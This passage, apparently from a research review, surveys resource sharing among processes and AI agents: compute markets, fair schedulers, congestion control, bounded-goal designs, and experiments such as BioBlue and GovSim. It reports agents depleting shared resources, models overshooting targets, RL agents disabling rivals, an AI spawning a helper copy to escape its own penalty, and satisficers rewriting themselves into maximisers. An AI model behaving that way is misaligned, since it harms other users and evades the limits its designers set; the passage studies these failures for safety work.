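For storage, they proposed that owners of the space charge rent, set by auction, and delete the data of any program that didn't pay. The rent is zero when nobody else wants the space. A process that fills an empty disk at midnight would pay nothing overnight, but its rent would rise in the morning when other processes began to bid. The rising rent would give the process a reason to release the storage, which it lacks under a stepwise baseline.

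Programs that rely on a piece of data would pay it a retainer, which would cover its rent. Data that nobody refers to would earn nothing and be deleted. This works even for abandoned objects that refer to one another in a loop across different companies' machines, because the loop has no outside income and eventually runs out of money for rent. Ordinary clean-up methods struggle to detect such loops when the companies don't trust one another. Miller and Drexler also noted that when several programs use the same data, each may wait for the others to pay.

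The scheme is theoretical. Its simple default programs would pursue their goals at any price, because ordinary software has to be reliable, so prices make sense only if some program further up will delay or drop work that costs more than it is worth. A coding agent has no reason to do this if its reward depends only on passing tests and its user pays the bill. A higher price would not change its behaviour until its budget ran out, and at that point the budget works as a quota.

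### A computing market on real machines

Huberman, who had compared networked programs to a biological community, later worked on a computing market at HP Labs. *Tycoon*, by Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues, describes a prototype of that market on 22 computers in California and England. Each computer runs its own auction, and users spend credits from a limited budget.

A user deposits a balance b on a machine and chooses a number of seconds t over which to spend it. The bid is b/t, and the user's share of the processor is

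share = (b/t) / (the sum of all users' b/t).

If two users each deposit 10 credits, one to spend over 100 seconds and the other over 300, their initial shares are 75% and 25%. The machine recalculates shares and payments every 10 seconds. A user who uses less than their full share pays proportionately less.

In one test, a user rendering frames for a film had about 20% of each machine and realised the job would finish late. The user shortened the spending period from 30,000 seconds to 300, and about 20 seconds later the frames were rendering faster. In another test, a low-priority job running alone rendered 1.1 frames per second, but its rate dropped to 0.2 when a job with a bid ten times as high arrived. The system could reallocate all 22 machines in under 30 seconds. It slowed programs that mainly used the processor by less than 5%, but slowed programs that read heavily from disk by more.

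The test most relevant to moderation gave two users the same balance and spending period. One ran a job continuously. The other waited 400 seconds before starting, by which time the first had spent roughly three-quarters of its money. The second user then got 75% of the cluster, whereas a scheduler with equal fixed weights would have given it 50%. It gained this larger share by waiting, and neither user changed a bid.

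However, the continuous user had spent that money while it was alone on the machines and harming nobody. It could have bid almost nothing, since a lone bidder gets the whole machine at any price. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is therefore not *strategyproof*, meaning that a user's best bid depends on what the others do. When several users compete, a selfish user who can save credits for later would bid less than the resource is worth to it, although Lai and colleagues write that bidding the full worth is best. Suppose a machine is worth 3 credits to one user and 1 to another, and each maximises the value it receives minus its bid. At equilibrium they bid about 0.56 and 0.19 credits and get 75% and 25% of the machine. The combined value is 2.5 credits, compared with 3 if the first user had the whole machine.

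The prototype managed only processor time, because its software couldn't yet divide memory or disk space. It also didn't specify how to distribute credits. Administrators could hand them out according to their own priorities, or users could earn them by contributing machines. A market gives users a reason to economise, but a user with a very large income can still take most of a cluster.

### Shares without a market

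The fixed-weight scheduler in that comparison uses *proportional share*, which divides a resource in proportion to the processes' weights, as Linux does with processor time. One method, lottery scheduling, issues tickets in proportion to the weights and draws one at random for each time slice. A process with 30 of 100 tickets should win about 30 slices out of 100, typically give or take 5. Over 10,000 slices it should win about 3,000, give or take 46, so its share gets very close to 30%.

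Neither rule gives a process a reason to keep its weight low. If a process can set the weight itself, a selfish one will choose the maximum for every task, and the weights will no longer show which tasks matter. In *Tycoon*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Lai, Huberman and Fine simulated this situation with 100 users who submitted tasks of random value to ten machines. A task was worth something only if it finished by its deadline.

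Users who set weights honestly got good results even under heavy load. Selfish users with no budget limit did well under moderate load, but the value they got fell to zero once the machines were saturated, because the machines spread their time over tasks that would all miss their deadlines. Selfish users with a limited income to spend on weights did much better, because marking one task as urgent left them less to spend on the next.

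An operator can avoid inflated weights by setting the weights itself, but it then has to find out which jobs are important. Lai and colleagues note that users sometimes deal with this by trading favours, where one user agrees not to run unimportant jobs while another has a critical one, in return for the same favour later. This works in small groups whose members trust each other, but it takes time and is unlikely to work among thousands of strangers' programs.

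### Why lying about needs does not help under dominant resource fairness

Proportional share divides one resource at a time, but most processes need several. Ghodsi and colleagues proposed comparing users by their *dominant share*, the largest share a user holds of any single resource. Their rule, dominant resource fairness, raises every user's dominant share at the same rate until a resource runs out.

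Their standard example has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is A's dominant resource. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is processors, at 1/3 per task. If A runs a tasks and B runs b tasks, equal dominant shares require

2a/9 = b/3,

and the processors run out when a + 3b = 9. The solution is a = 3 and b = 2. A gets 3 processors and 12 GB, B gets 6 processors and 2 GB, and each has a dominant share of 2/3. If the operator had split both resources down the middle, A could have run only 2.25 tasks and B only 1.5 (counting partly completed tasks).

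Suppose A now lies about what its tasks need while B tells the truth:

| A's claim per task | What A receives | Real tasks A can run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 4 GB (true) | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| 1 processor, 8 GB | 1.8 processors, 14.4 GB | 1.8 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 processor, 2 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |

If A exaggerates its memory needs, each task counts for more toward the common ceiling, so A reaches it after fewer tasks. If it exaggerates its processor needs, the processors run out sooner and the ceiling is lower for both users. If it understates its memory needs, it gets extra processors but not enough memory to use them. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that users whose tasks need resources in fixed proportions can't gain by misreporting their needs.

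A selfish process therefore reports its needs truthfully, but it doesn't necessarily take less. The rule doesn't account for the value of tasks, so a user with an endless supply of pointless tasks is entitled to the same dominant share as a user with urgent ones, and has no reason to give any of it up. The proof also takes the list of users as given, so it doesn't cover an owner who registers as several users.

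### Slowing down when the line is full

Auctions and schedulers need someone to run them, but an internet sender can often adjust its own rate using only lost packets as a congestion signal. Most internet traffic uses TCP, a set of rules under which each sender raises its rate by a fixed amount at a time until it detects congestion, then cuts the rate by a fixed proportion. This method is called *additive increase and multiplicative decrease*.

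Suppose two senders share a line with a capacity of 10. They start at 8 and 2, add 1 at each step, and halve their rates whenever the total exceeds 10:

| Moment | Sender A | Sender B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Total exceeds 10 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| After halving | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total next exceeds 10 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| After halving | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and each cut halves it, so the senders approach equal shares without knowing each other's rates or how many other senders there are. However, they leave some of the line unused after every cut.

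The same idea can allocate memory and processors. Alam, Wirth and colleagues (2018), in *Derandomized Distributed Multi-resource Allocation with Little Communication Overhead*, designed a version for phones, cameras and other devices that share a small data centre nearby. When total demand for a resource exceeds its capacity, the data centre broadcasts a single bit. Each device then multiplies its demand by

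1 − s(1 − β),

where β is a common reduction factor and s is a number between 0 and 1 that the device calculates from its own costs and its average past use. With β = 0.5, a device with s = 0.2 cuts its demand by 10% and one with s = 0.8 cuts it by 40%. In simulations, the long-run averages came close to the allocation that a central planner with everyone's cost figures would have chosen. The devices never revealed those figures, and the number of signals did not depend on how many devices took part.

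Alam and colleagues assume that every device follows the rule, but nobody checks s, so a selfish device could set it to 0 and never cut back. In the two-sender example, suppose both senders have reached 5 and A stops responding to congestion. After four more signals, A is at 9 and B, which still halves its rate at each signal, is at 1.25.

### What selfish senders do

*On incremental deployability* (2018) models two senders sharing one line as a prisoner's dilemma. Each sender does better by abandoning congestion control whatever the other does, so both abandon it in the only equilibrium, although both would be better off if both kept it. The paper argues that any general explanation of why TCP is stable has to rely on conditional cooperation, in which senders hold back as long as others do.

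But the harm a selfish sender can do depends on what happens when its packets get lost. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues used mathematical analysis and simulation to find the equilibrium when every sender adjusts its congestion control to maximise its own throughput. With an older version of TCP called Reno, and routers that simply discard new packets when their queues are full, the equilibrium was reasonably efficient. A Reno sender that loses several packets at once often has to stop and wait, so a sender that overloads the line slows itself down too.

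With SACK, a newer version of TCP, the equilibrium was very inefficient. In SACK the receiver reports exactly which packets arrived, so the sender can resend the missing ones and carry on. This helps TCP recover from accidental losses, but it also reduces the penalty for a sender that causes losses.

Akella and colleagues found that routers could restore efficiency without keeping a separate queue for each sender. Their remedy builds on CHOKe, in which the router compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue and discards both if they come from the same flow of traffic. The more of the queue a sender fills, the more likely its packets are to match and be discarded. The router doesn't need to record who has sent what, so the method uses fewer resources than fair queueing.

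The predicted collapse didn't happen. Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, point out that senders who followed the SACK equilibrium would turn congestion control off altogether, yet SACK was spreading and the internet kept working. One possible reason, which Akella and colleagues had raised, is that users find it technically difficult to modify their machines. Christin and colleagues turned this into a model. If a line has capacity c and each of n senders increases its rate by α per step, a sender with a total of A in competing increases gets

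cα / (A + α).

When everyone uses the standard α of 1, a sender who raises its own α by K gains at most cK/n. With many senders, this is a tiny fraction of the line's capacity and may not be worth the trouble.

The gain looks larger when compared with the sender's original speed. On a line with 1,000 senders, raising α from 1 to 2 increases the sender's share from 0.1% to almost 0.2%, which nearly doubles its speed. The explanation therefore depends on how much effort the change takes. It takes substantial effort for most people, but it could take very little for an AI agent that is trying to finish a large download and has permission to edit the machine's network settings. None of these papers tested such an agent. They do suggest that today's senders may show restraint largely because few people change the default settings, so software that can easily change them might not show the same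 restraint.

### Old information can make demand swing

Prices and congestion signals take time to arrive and may be out of date when they do. Even processes designed to moderate their use can overload a line if they all act on the same outdated signal. Delay can also keep demand swinging indefinitely when only a few processes react at a time.

Suppose many processes are divided between two identical machines, with 60% on the first. In each round, a tenth of them reconsider and choose whichever machine the latest report lists as less busy. With current reports, the split soon stays within about 5 percentage points of even. If the reports are five rounds old, processes keep leaving the first machine for five rounds after it has become the less busy one. Its share falls to 29%, climbs to 72%, and keeps swinging over about that range. The swings are wider if more processes reconsider each round,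 because more of them move before the reports show the change.

Hogg and Huberman studied a more general model of this kind, in which delayed and imperfect information can produce chaotic behaviour as well as regular swings. In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1990), they proposed rewarding performance, so that the share of processes that follow effective strategies grows at the expense of the others. An almost uniform population then becomes diverse, and the system settles into a stable state.

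The two-machine example shows why diversity helps. Suppose a few processes assume that the report is out of date and choose the machine it lists as busier. They often get the quieter machine because the other processes have all chosen the other one. If rewards increase their numbers until half the processes use each strategy, the two groups' choices offset each other and the load settles at an even split. Hogg and Huberman's result is theoretical, and it requires a minimum amount of diversity. A company that runs thousands of copies of one agent with the same instructions starts with very little diversity.

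*Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) considers the same problem and suggests a stranger remedy, selective misinformation, in which some processes receive false reports so that they don't all move to the same resource at once. But a process that learns that some reports are false has less reason to act on any of them, including accurate warnings of congestion.

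A computing market can have this problem too. Tycoon's machines update their entries in a shared directory every 30 seconds, so many bidders could see the same cheap machine and rush to it together. Tycoon's standard bidding program splits a user's budget so that one more credit would buy the same value on every machine it bids on. This reduces the risk because most users then move only part of their demand at once.

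### Coding agents need memory in short bursts

Many of these mechanisms were designed for processes whose needs last long enough for a price or signal to take effect. *AgentCgroup*, which measured the memory spikes mentioned earlier, shows that coding agents' needs are often too brief for this. The study ran the agent program Claude Code on 111 software tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and on 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, all on a single machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory.

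The agents used little processor time, on average 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. Memory limited how many agents the machine could run. An agent's peak could reach 2 to 4 GB, so if every agent reserved its peak, the machine could hold only 32 to 64 of them, and they would use less than 36% of its processor capacity. A market like Tycoon's prototype, which sold only processor time, would charge these agents for the resource they were least likely to exhaust.

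Between bursts, an agent needed about 185 MB of memory. The bursts came mostly from the tools it ran, especially test suites, and lasted a second or two. A market that recalculates shares every 10 seconds could miss a burst entirely. In the most extreme task, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. Dominant resource fairness would treat memory as such an agent's dominant resource if it used the peak, but processors if it used the average. At its peak, the agent holds about 3% of the machine's memory, far more than its share of the processors. On average, it holds about 0.2% of the memory, less than the 0.55% of the processors that a typical Haiku agent uses.

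Even an honest agent may not know its needs in advance, so it can't always report them accurately. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks, and the length of an agent's conversation with its model hardly predicted it. In three runs of one task, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and wrote a different solution each time. Many agents also repeated failing tests. With each model, at least 85% of tasks included three or more consecutive runs of the same test command, and one agent repeated a test 56 times. This repetition could leave up to 502 MB of memory unreleased.

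An agent that is killed for exceeding its limit loses its working context and may take a completely different approach when it restarts. *AgentCgroup* proposes a controller that slows or freezes processes instead. It puts each tool call in its own control group, so a limit on a test suite doesn't also restrict the agent program that started it. The controller enforces these limits inside the operating system's kernel, which can react within microseconds.

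The agent can also tell the controller before a tool call whether it expects to need a lot of memory or a little, and the controller sets the limit accordingly. If the call still runs out of memory, the controller sends the agent a plain-English message that gives the peak memory use and suggests trying something smaller. This congestion signal could work well for a careless agent, which might then run one test file instead of the whole suite.

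The evaluation tested only the part that enforces limits. The researchers replayed recorded memory use from three agent runs at 50 times normal speed, with one run marked as high priority. The runs together needed about 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB. Without the controller, the system killed one of the low-priority runs. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority run took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the slowest 5% of the high-priority run's memory requests took at least 71 milliseconds without the controller and at least 50 with it. These results were measured on a working system, but a recorded run can't change in response to a message, so nobody yet knows whether live agents would respond to the advice.

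A selfish agent would use the declarations to request a high limit before every call, since there is no penalty for doing so. The selfish users in the simulation similarly gave every task the maximum weight. The operator could give each agent a limited number of high-memory calls, or charge for the limit it requests as well as the memory it uses. Either would give the agent a reason to save its requests for the calls that need them, as long as the agent or its owner cares about running out of calls or budget.

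## Can a process be built to stop wanting more?

Prices and quotas don't change a process's goal, so a process with an open-ended goal still takes as much as its budget or quota allows. A designer who controls the goal can instead write it so that additional resources contribute less and less to it, or nothing.

### Four ways to value memory

Suppose one process runs on a machine with 10 units of memory and holds m of them. If each unit adds the same amount to the process's score, it takes all 10.

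Under *diminishing returns*, each unit adds less than the one before. A common formula is a logarithm:

V(m) = ln(1 + m)

The first unit of memory adds 0.69, the fifth 0.18 and the tenth 0.10. Every unit still adds something, so if there is no penalty for using memory, the process takes all ten. Diminishing returns lead to moderation only when there is a penalty. If the penalty is c per unit, the process does best to stop where the value of a little more memory, 1/(1 + m), has fallen to c. It then holds m = 1/c − 1 units, which is 4 at a penalty of 0.2 and 1 at a penalty of 0.5. A process that valued every unit at 0.3 would take all ten units at a penalty of 0.2 and none at 0.5.

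*Satisficing* means accepting any result above a threshold θ:

accept any m with V(m) ≥ θ

With the same V and a threshold of 1.6, 4 units are enough, because ln 5 is about 1.61. But 7 or 10 units also meet the threshold. A process that tries small requests first takes 4, while one that tries large requests first takes 10. To make a satisficer moderate, the designer also has to specify which acceptable option it should choose, such as the smallest.

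A *homeostatic goal* has a target range, like the range in which a body keeps its temperature. With a target m*, a tolerance h and a weight w, one version is

V(m) = 0 if |m − m*| ≤ h, and −w|m − m*| otherwise.

Suppose the target is 4 units of memory, the tolerance is 1 and the weight is 10. Holding 3 to 5 units incurs no penalty, while holding 9 scores −50. A homeostatic process therefore has a reason to return surplus memory, and a satisficer does not. But the homeostatic process also has a reason to keep at least 3 units after finishing its task, unless the designer then lowers the target to zero.

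*Quantilisation* starts from a list of ordinary actions and how often each occurs. The process ranks these actions by value, keeps the best fraction q of them, and picks one at random instead of taking the very best:

Q(a) = P(a)/q if action a is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise

Here P(a) is the ordinary probability of the action and Q(a) is the probability that the process chooses it. Suppose the ordinary actions are past jobs' memory requests, and larger requests are more valuable to the process:

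| Units requested | Past jobs | Choice with q = 0.5 | Choice with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| 6 | 9% | 18% | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Average request | 2.8 units | 4.0 units | 6.4 units |

A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary jobs. If ordinary jobs rarely do something harmful, a quantiliser rarely does it either, and its expected harm is at most 1/q times theirs.

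That bound assumes that the harm from one process's action doesn't depend on what the others do, which is often false on a shared machine. Two ordinary jobs request an average of 5.6 units between them, which fits, but two quantilisers with q = 0.1 request 12.8, which doesn't. The chance that both request the whole machine rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a factor of 1/q². With n quantilisers, the factor can be as large as 1/qⁿ.

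### Can learning agents acquire a bounded goal?

A designer can write any of these formulas into a reward, but an agent still has to learn to act on it. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) tests whether agents learn to do so in gridworlds. The November 2025 version has eight main environments and a simpler one that checks whether an agent can find food. The agents move around a 5 by 5 grid surrounded by a wall.

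In the homeostasis environment, an agent earns points for eating but loses points when its food level is too low or too high. A harder version adds drink, so the agent must manage two levels, and eating more doesn't make up for thirst. Two further versions add resources with no upper limit, gold in one and both gold and silver in the other.

The sustainability environment scores an agent only on the food it eats. Food grows back in random squares, but more slowly when little is left, and not at all once it is gone. While the agent is eating, no new food appears elsewhere.

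The sharing environment has two agents and one square of food that never runs out. Only one agent can eat at a time. An agent earns points for eating and loses them for hunger and for moving. It also earns a cooperation score each time the other agent eats.

Pihlakas tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three kinds of neural network. Each combination had 100 separate training runs of about a million steps, followed by 100 test episodes of 400 steps. The language model GPT-4o-mini had only one training episode and one test episode per environment, so its scores are much less certain. An agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules provided rough lower and upper limits for the scores. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes. Its ranges cover the different networks and, for PPO in the sharing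 environment, two ways of training the pair of agents.

| Environment | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.8 | −91.6 to −90.7 | −92.4 to −92.3 | −92.3 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and drink homeostasis | −181.8 | −184.4 to −182.1 | −184.6 to −184.5 | −184.6 to −184.5 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
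| Sustainability | 9.0 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 1.1 to 4.7 | 0.2 to 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sharing | −87.5 | −87.3 to −81.8 | −90.1 to −88.9 | −89.4 to −89.0 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

DQN was almost perfect when more food was always better, but did about as badly as the random agent once there was a target range. The handwritten rules kept food within range, so the task was possible. Adding gold and silver changed little. The best DQN scored −173.5 and GPT-4o-mini scored −167.6, while the rules scored 16.8.

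These average scores combine the penalties for eating too much and too little, so they don't show that the agents were greedy. GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 with food alone and −185.50 with food and drink. The second score is exactly twice the first, as one would expect if the agent neglected both needs, but other behaviour could produce the same numbers.

Finding the food was also part of the difficulty. When the layout stayed the same throughout training and testing, the best sharing score rose to −5.5 for DQN and −3.6 for PPO, still below the 48.5 scored by the rules. The best homeostasis score rose only to −72.9, so holding a target remained hard even on a familiar map.

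The sustainability results are the most relevant to common-pool resources. The handwritten agent scored 0.6. It tried to eat and keep its food level in range, but its rules took little account of regrowth. The random agent scored 9.0 because it was slow to find the food, which had time to spread across the map. Limiting an agent's appetite does not by itself ensure that it uses a resource at a safe rate.

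Averages can also hide rare failures. In some of Pihlakas's DQN cases, the agent did very well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. At that rate, a cluster that starts hundreds of agents a day would have bad failures every day.

### Language models that overshot their targets

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map. They tested two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simulations where the model only had to reply with one or two numbers at each step. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps. It could see its past actions and rewards, and the instructions described the goal.

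Both models largely succeeded with one homeostatic target. The level changed at random between steps, and the model decided how much to add. It lost no points for deviations of up to 10 units and lost 10 points per unit for larger ones.

With two independent targets, both models sometimes pushed one level far above its range. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to overshoot at step 8, and from step 31 it usually increased its consumption by 5 units each step. It finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. At step 99 it earned 325 points for consuming 325 units but lost more than 100,000 points for being so far above the target. In another run, the model behaved sensibly until about step 42 and finished 227 units too high.

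A third simulation tested diminishing returns. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two stocks, A and B. Raising a stock from T to T + a earned

log₁.₀₁(T + a) − log₁.₀₁(T),

so it paid to add to whichever stock was smaller. A further penalty applied when the stocks were unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into A from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. By the last step, 10 more units of A earned 0.9 points, whereas 10 units of B would have earned 6.3. The penalty for imbalance at that step was 460 points. Performance improved when the instructions stated that balancing was beneficial, but some runs still failed. In one of those, GPT-4o mini put everything into B from step 6 onwards.

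The models could also take too little. In the fourth simulation, they harvested a stock of up to 20 units that grew back faster when more was left. At full stock, the regrowth formula allows a steady harvest of 5 units per step. GPT-4o mini settled into a cycle of harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units and continued it after the stock was full, leaving about two-fifths of the sustainable harvest unused. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed regrowth but did not exhaust the stock.

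Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates. They read the logs by hand and describe the patterns they found, noting that some runs succeeded throughout. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averaging would hide these patterns, since failures start at different steps and can affect either objective. This justifies not averaging the curves, but a count of failed runs would still have been useful. They add that a model usually doesn't recover once it starts to fail.

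The cause is unknown. The models may be copying patterns in their own recent replies, which would fit both the repeating harvests and the run in which requests grew by 5 at a time. Or they may be falling back on maximising a single number. Neither explanation requires a model to gain anything by overshooting, and in these simulations overshooting lost points. The results come from two old models that shared nothing with other agents, so they are weak evidence about current agents on a cluster. They do show that a model told about a bounded goal can pursue it correctly for dozens of steps and then stop doing so.

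### Taking more to be certain of enough

Even an agent that pursues a bounded goal perfectly may gather resources to make success more certain. Suppose a process earns 1 if a calculation finishes and 0 if it doesn't, with no bonus for finishing it twice. Each copy of the calculation uses 1 unit of memory and has a 10% chance of crashing. If k copies run independently, the chance that at least one finishes is

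1 − 0.1ᵏ.

A task succeeds 90% of the time with one copy running, 99% with two and 99.9% with three. The tenth copy adds less than a billionth to the chance of success, but any gain raises the expected score, so a process that maximises that score keeps adding copies until the machine is full. A penalty of 0.01 per copy would stop it at two, because the third adds only 0.009.

A homeostatic goal for memory stops a process from hoarding memory, since extra memory would take the process out of its target range. But the goal limits only the resource the designer chose to include, so the process could still use a lot of processor time to check its memory level repeatedly, or block other programs that might disturb it.

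A commenter on Pihlakas's proposals described a version of this problem that involves a helper. In the example, an AI's only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It is also "lazy", meaning that it incurs a small penalty for every thought and action, so it won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy its own code without the penalty, and let the copy work on the fortress. The gain would still be small, but the original AI would incur almost no penalty.

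Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and regards homeostasis as one of several properties that a safe agent needs. But he disputed the claim that the agent loses nothing by creating a helper, because the agent is accountable for what the helper does. A well-designed helper would also have several goals with diminishing returns, so it would stop building walls once other goals needed more attention. People who order 100 paperclips usually intend to take them away, so the AI shouldn't need to guard them forever.

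This reply describes how a designer should build the agent, but the objection is about an agent built without those features. In the calculation example, the best choice depends on whether a helper's memory use counts against the process that created it. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit, two copies leave the process with a score of 0.97. If it could hand the work to a helper whose memory wasn't counted, ten copies would score almost 1. If the helper's memory were counted too, ten copies would score about 0.90, and the process would do better with two. Pihlakas plans a gridworld in which an agent can create well-behaved or runaway helpers and has to learn to create only well-behaved ones.

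Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that satisficers may turn into maximisers. A satisficer that requires an expected score of 0.95 will accept any action that reaches it. Running two copies and rewriting its own code to maximise the score both qualify. The satisficing rule doesn't favour either, so the outcome depends on which the process finds first. Self-modification is more of a concern when the threshold is hard to reach, because building a better optimiser may then be easier than finding a good plan directly.

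A quantiliser is partly protected against this because it never chooses an action that ordinary processes never take. But if one ordinary process in a thousand rewrites itself, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could do so one time in ten.

### What a bounded goal leaves out

A bounded goal limits how much a process tries to get, while an impact penalty lowers its score for what others lose. Suppose four processes share the ten-unit machine, and each has the target range of 3 to 5 units. Together they need at least 12 units. Max-min fairness would give each 2.5, so a process that reaches its target takes more than its fair share, and its goal gives it no reason to take less. Pihlakas's sharing environment likewise needs a separate cooperation score, because an agent's own food level doesn't reflect whether the other agent has eaten.

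A homeostatic process doesn't need a baseline or any information about other processes. It gives back its surplus even if nobody has measured the harm. The drawback is that it also stops at 5 units on an idle machine.

A designer can combine the two approaches. Diminishing returns make an impact penalty easier to set, because they rule out the earlier case in which no flat penalty could make a process stop at 4 units. With a penalty weight of λ and a deviation equal to the fraction of memory that others lose, the process maximises

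ln(1 + m) − λm/10

when others want every unit it takes. It then holds 4 units at λ = 2 and 1 unit at λ = 5. When nobody else wants the memory, the penalty is zero and the process can use all ten.

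## How do groups of AI agents behave when they share a scarce resource?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a process does what its score rewards. The experiments below show how groups of trained or prompted AI agents behave when they have to share simulated apples, fish or places on a server. None of the agents had an impact penalty, so the results mainly show what a penalty would have to correct.

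### Agents that stripped an orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built the environment behind Commons Harvest, the apple game that Mohamed and colleagues used. Agents move around a map and earn a reward for each apple they collect. Apples regrow faster when more uneaten apples are nearby, and once an area is bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. Each agent sees only the part of the map around it. It can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps, and firing the beam does not add to or subtract from its reward.

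A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, but groups at first did not. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

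The agents had learned to shoot one another rather than to hold back, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment and gave the apples time to regrow. With the beam disabled, the behaviour they learned was much less sustainable. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam. That agent took over a territory, harvested sustainably inside it and collected more apples than the others. The equivalent on a cluster would be a process that kills other people's jobs. The cluster would then run smoothly, and this would look like a success on a measure based only on load.

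Apples also differ from processor time because taking too many now reduces the later supply, whereas an overloaded processor regains its full capacity as soon as the load falls. The loss is especially severe in HarvestPatch, a version of the game in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021). Its apples grow in separate patches, and once an agent takes the last apple in a patch, no more grow there for the rest of the episode.

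### GovSim: language models around a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts language models in a similar position with a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish stock collapses. Each agent's reward is its total catch over at most 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

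If the stock is h, the group can catch x without shrinking next month's stock as long as

2(h − x) ≥ h,

so x can be at most h/2. From a full lake, that is 10 tons per agent. A small excess is enough to destroy the fishery. If each agent takes 12 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

Each model had 15 runs, five in each scenario. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and eight of the models in the main results never did. Several of those eight used up everything in the first month, which gave each agent an average of 20 units, compared with the 120 it would have received by taking 10 a month.

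Among the models that sometimes succeeded, agents overused the resource by about a fifth more when they couldn't talk to each other. When Piatti and colleagues added a new agent whose only goal was its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, although in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Adding one sentence had a larger effect, increasing average survival by four months. The sentence stated that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which an agent considers what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate it.

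### Has restraint improved since 2024?

Later experiments changed GovSim's rules, so their results are only roughly comparable. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) ran the fishery with eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each condition had 40 runs of up to 12 rounds. Every agent needed 7 tons a round and permanently dropped out if it couldn't cover that from its catch or savings. In some conditions, the agents could also write laws as short Python programs and vote on them, and the laws that passed then applied to them.

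In the easiest version, a full lake could supply 50 tons a round, and the agents needed 35. In the middle version, the lake's capacity shrank until the average supply over the whole game only just matched the need. In the hardest version, it shrank until the lake could supply 28 tons a round, enough for four agents but not five.

| Supply | Condition | Lasted 12 rounds with at least one agent | Lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved |
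|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | No laws | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Plenty | Laws | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough | No laws | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Barely enough | Laws | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | No laws | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Too little for five | Laws | 25.0% | 2.5% |
| Too little for five | Laws and extended reasoning | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| Too little for five | Laws and a stocked treasury | 32.5% | 27.5% |

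The 72.5% in the first row, an average over eight models of mixed size, is higher than GPT-4o's 53.3% in 2024. However, Rehm's agents had a stated need below the sustainable catch, which may have given them a natural place to stop. The benefit of laws when fish were plentiful is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The middle version tests restraint better. All five agents could have survived by saving some of the early surplus, but they almost never did. In the hardest version, four agents could have lived on 28 tons indefinitely, yet on average fewer than one remained at the end.

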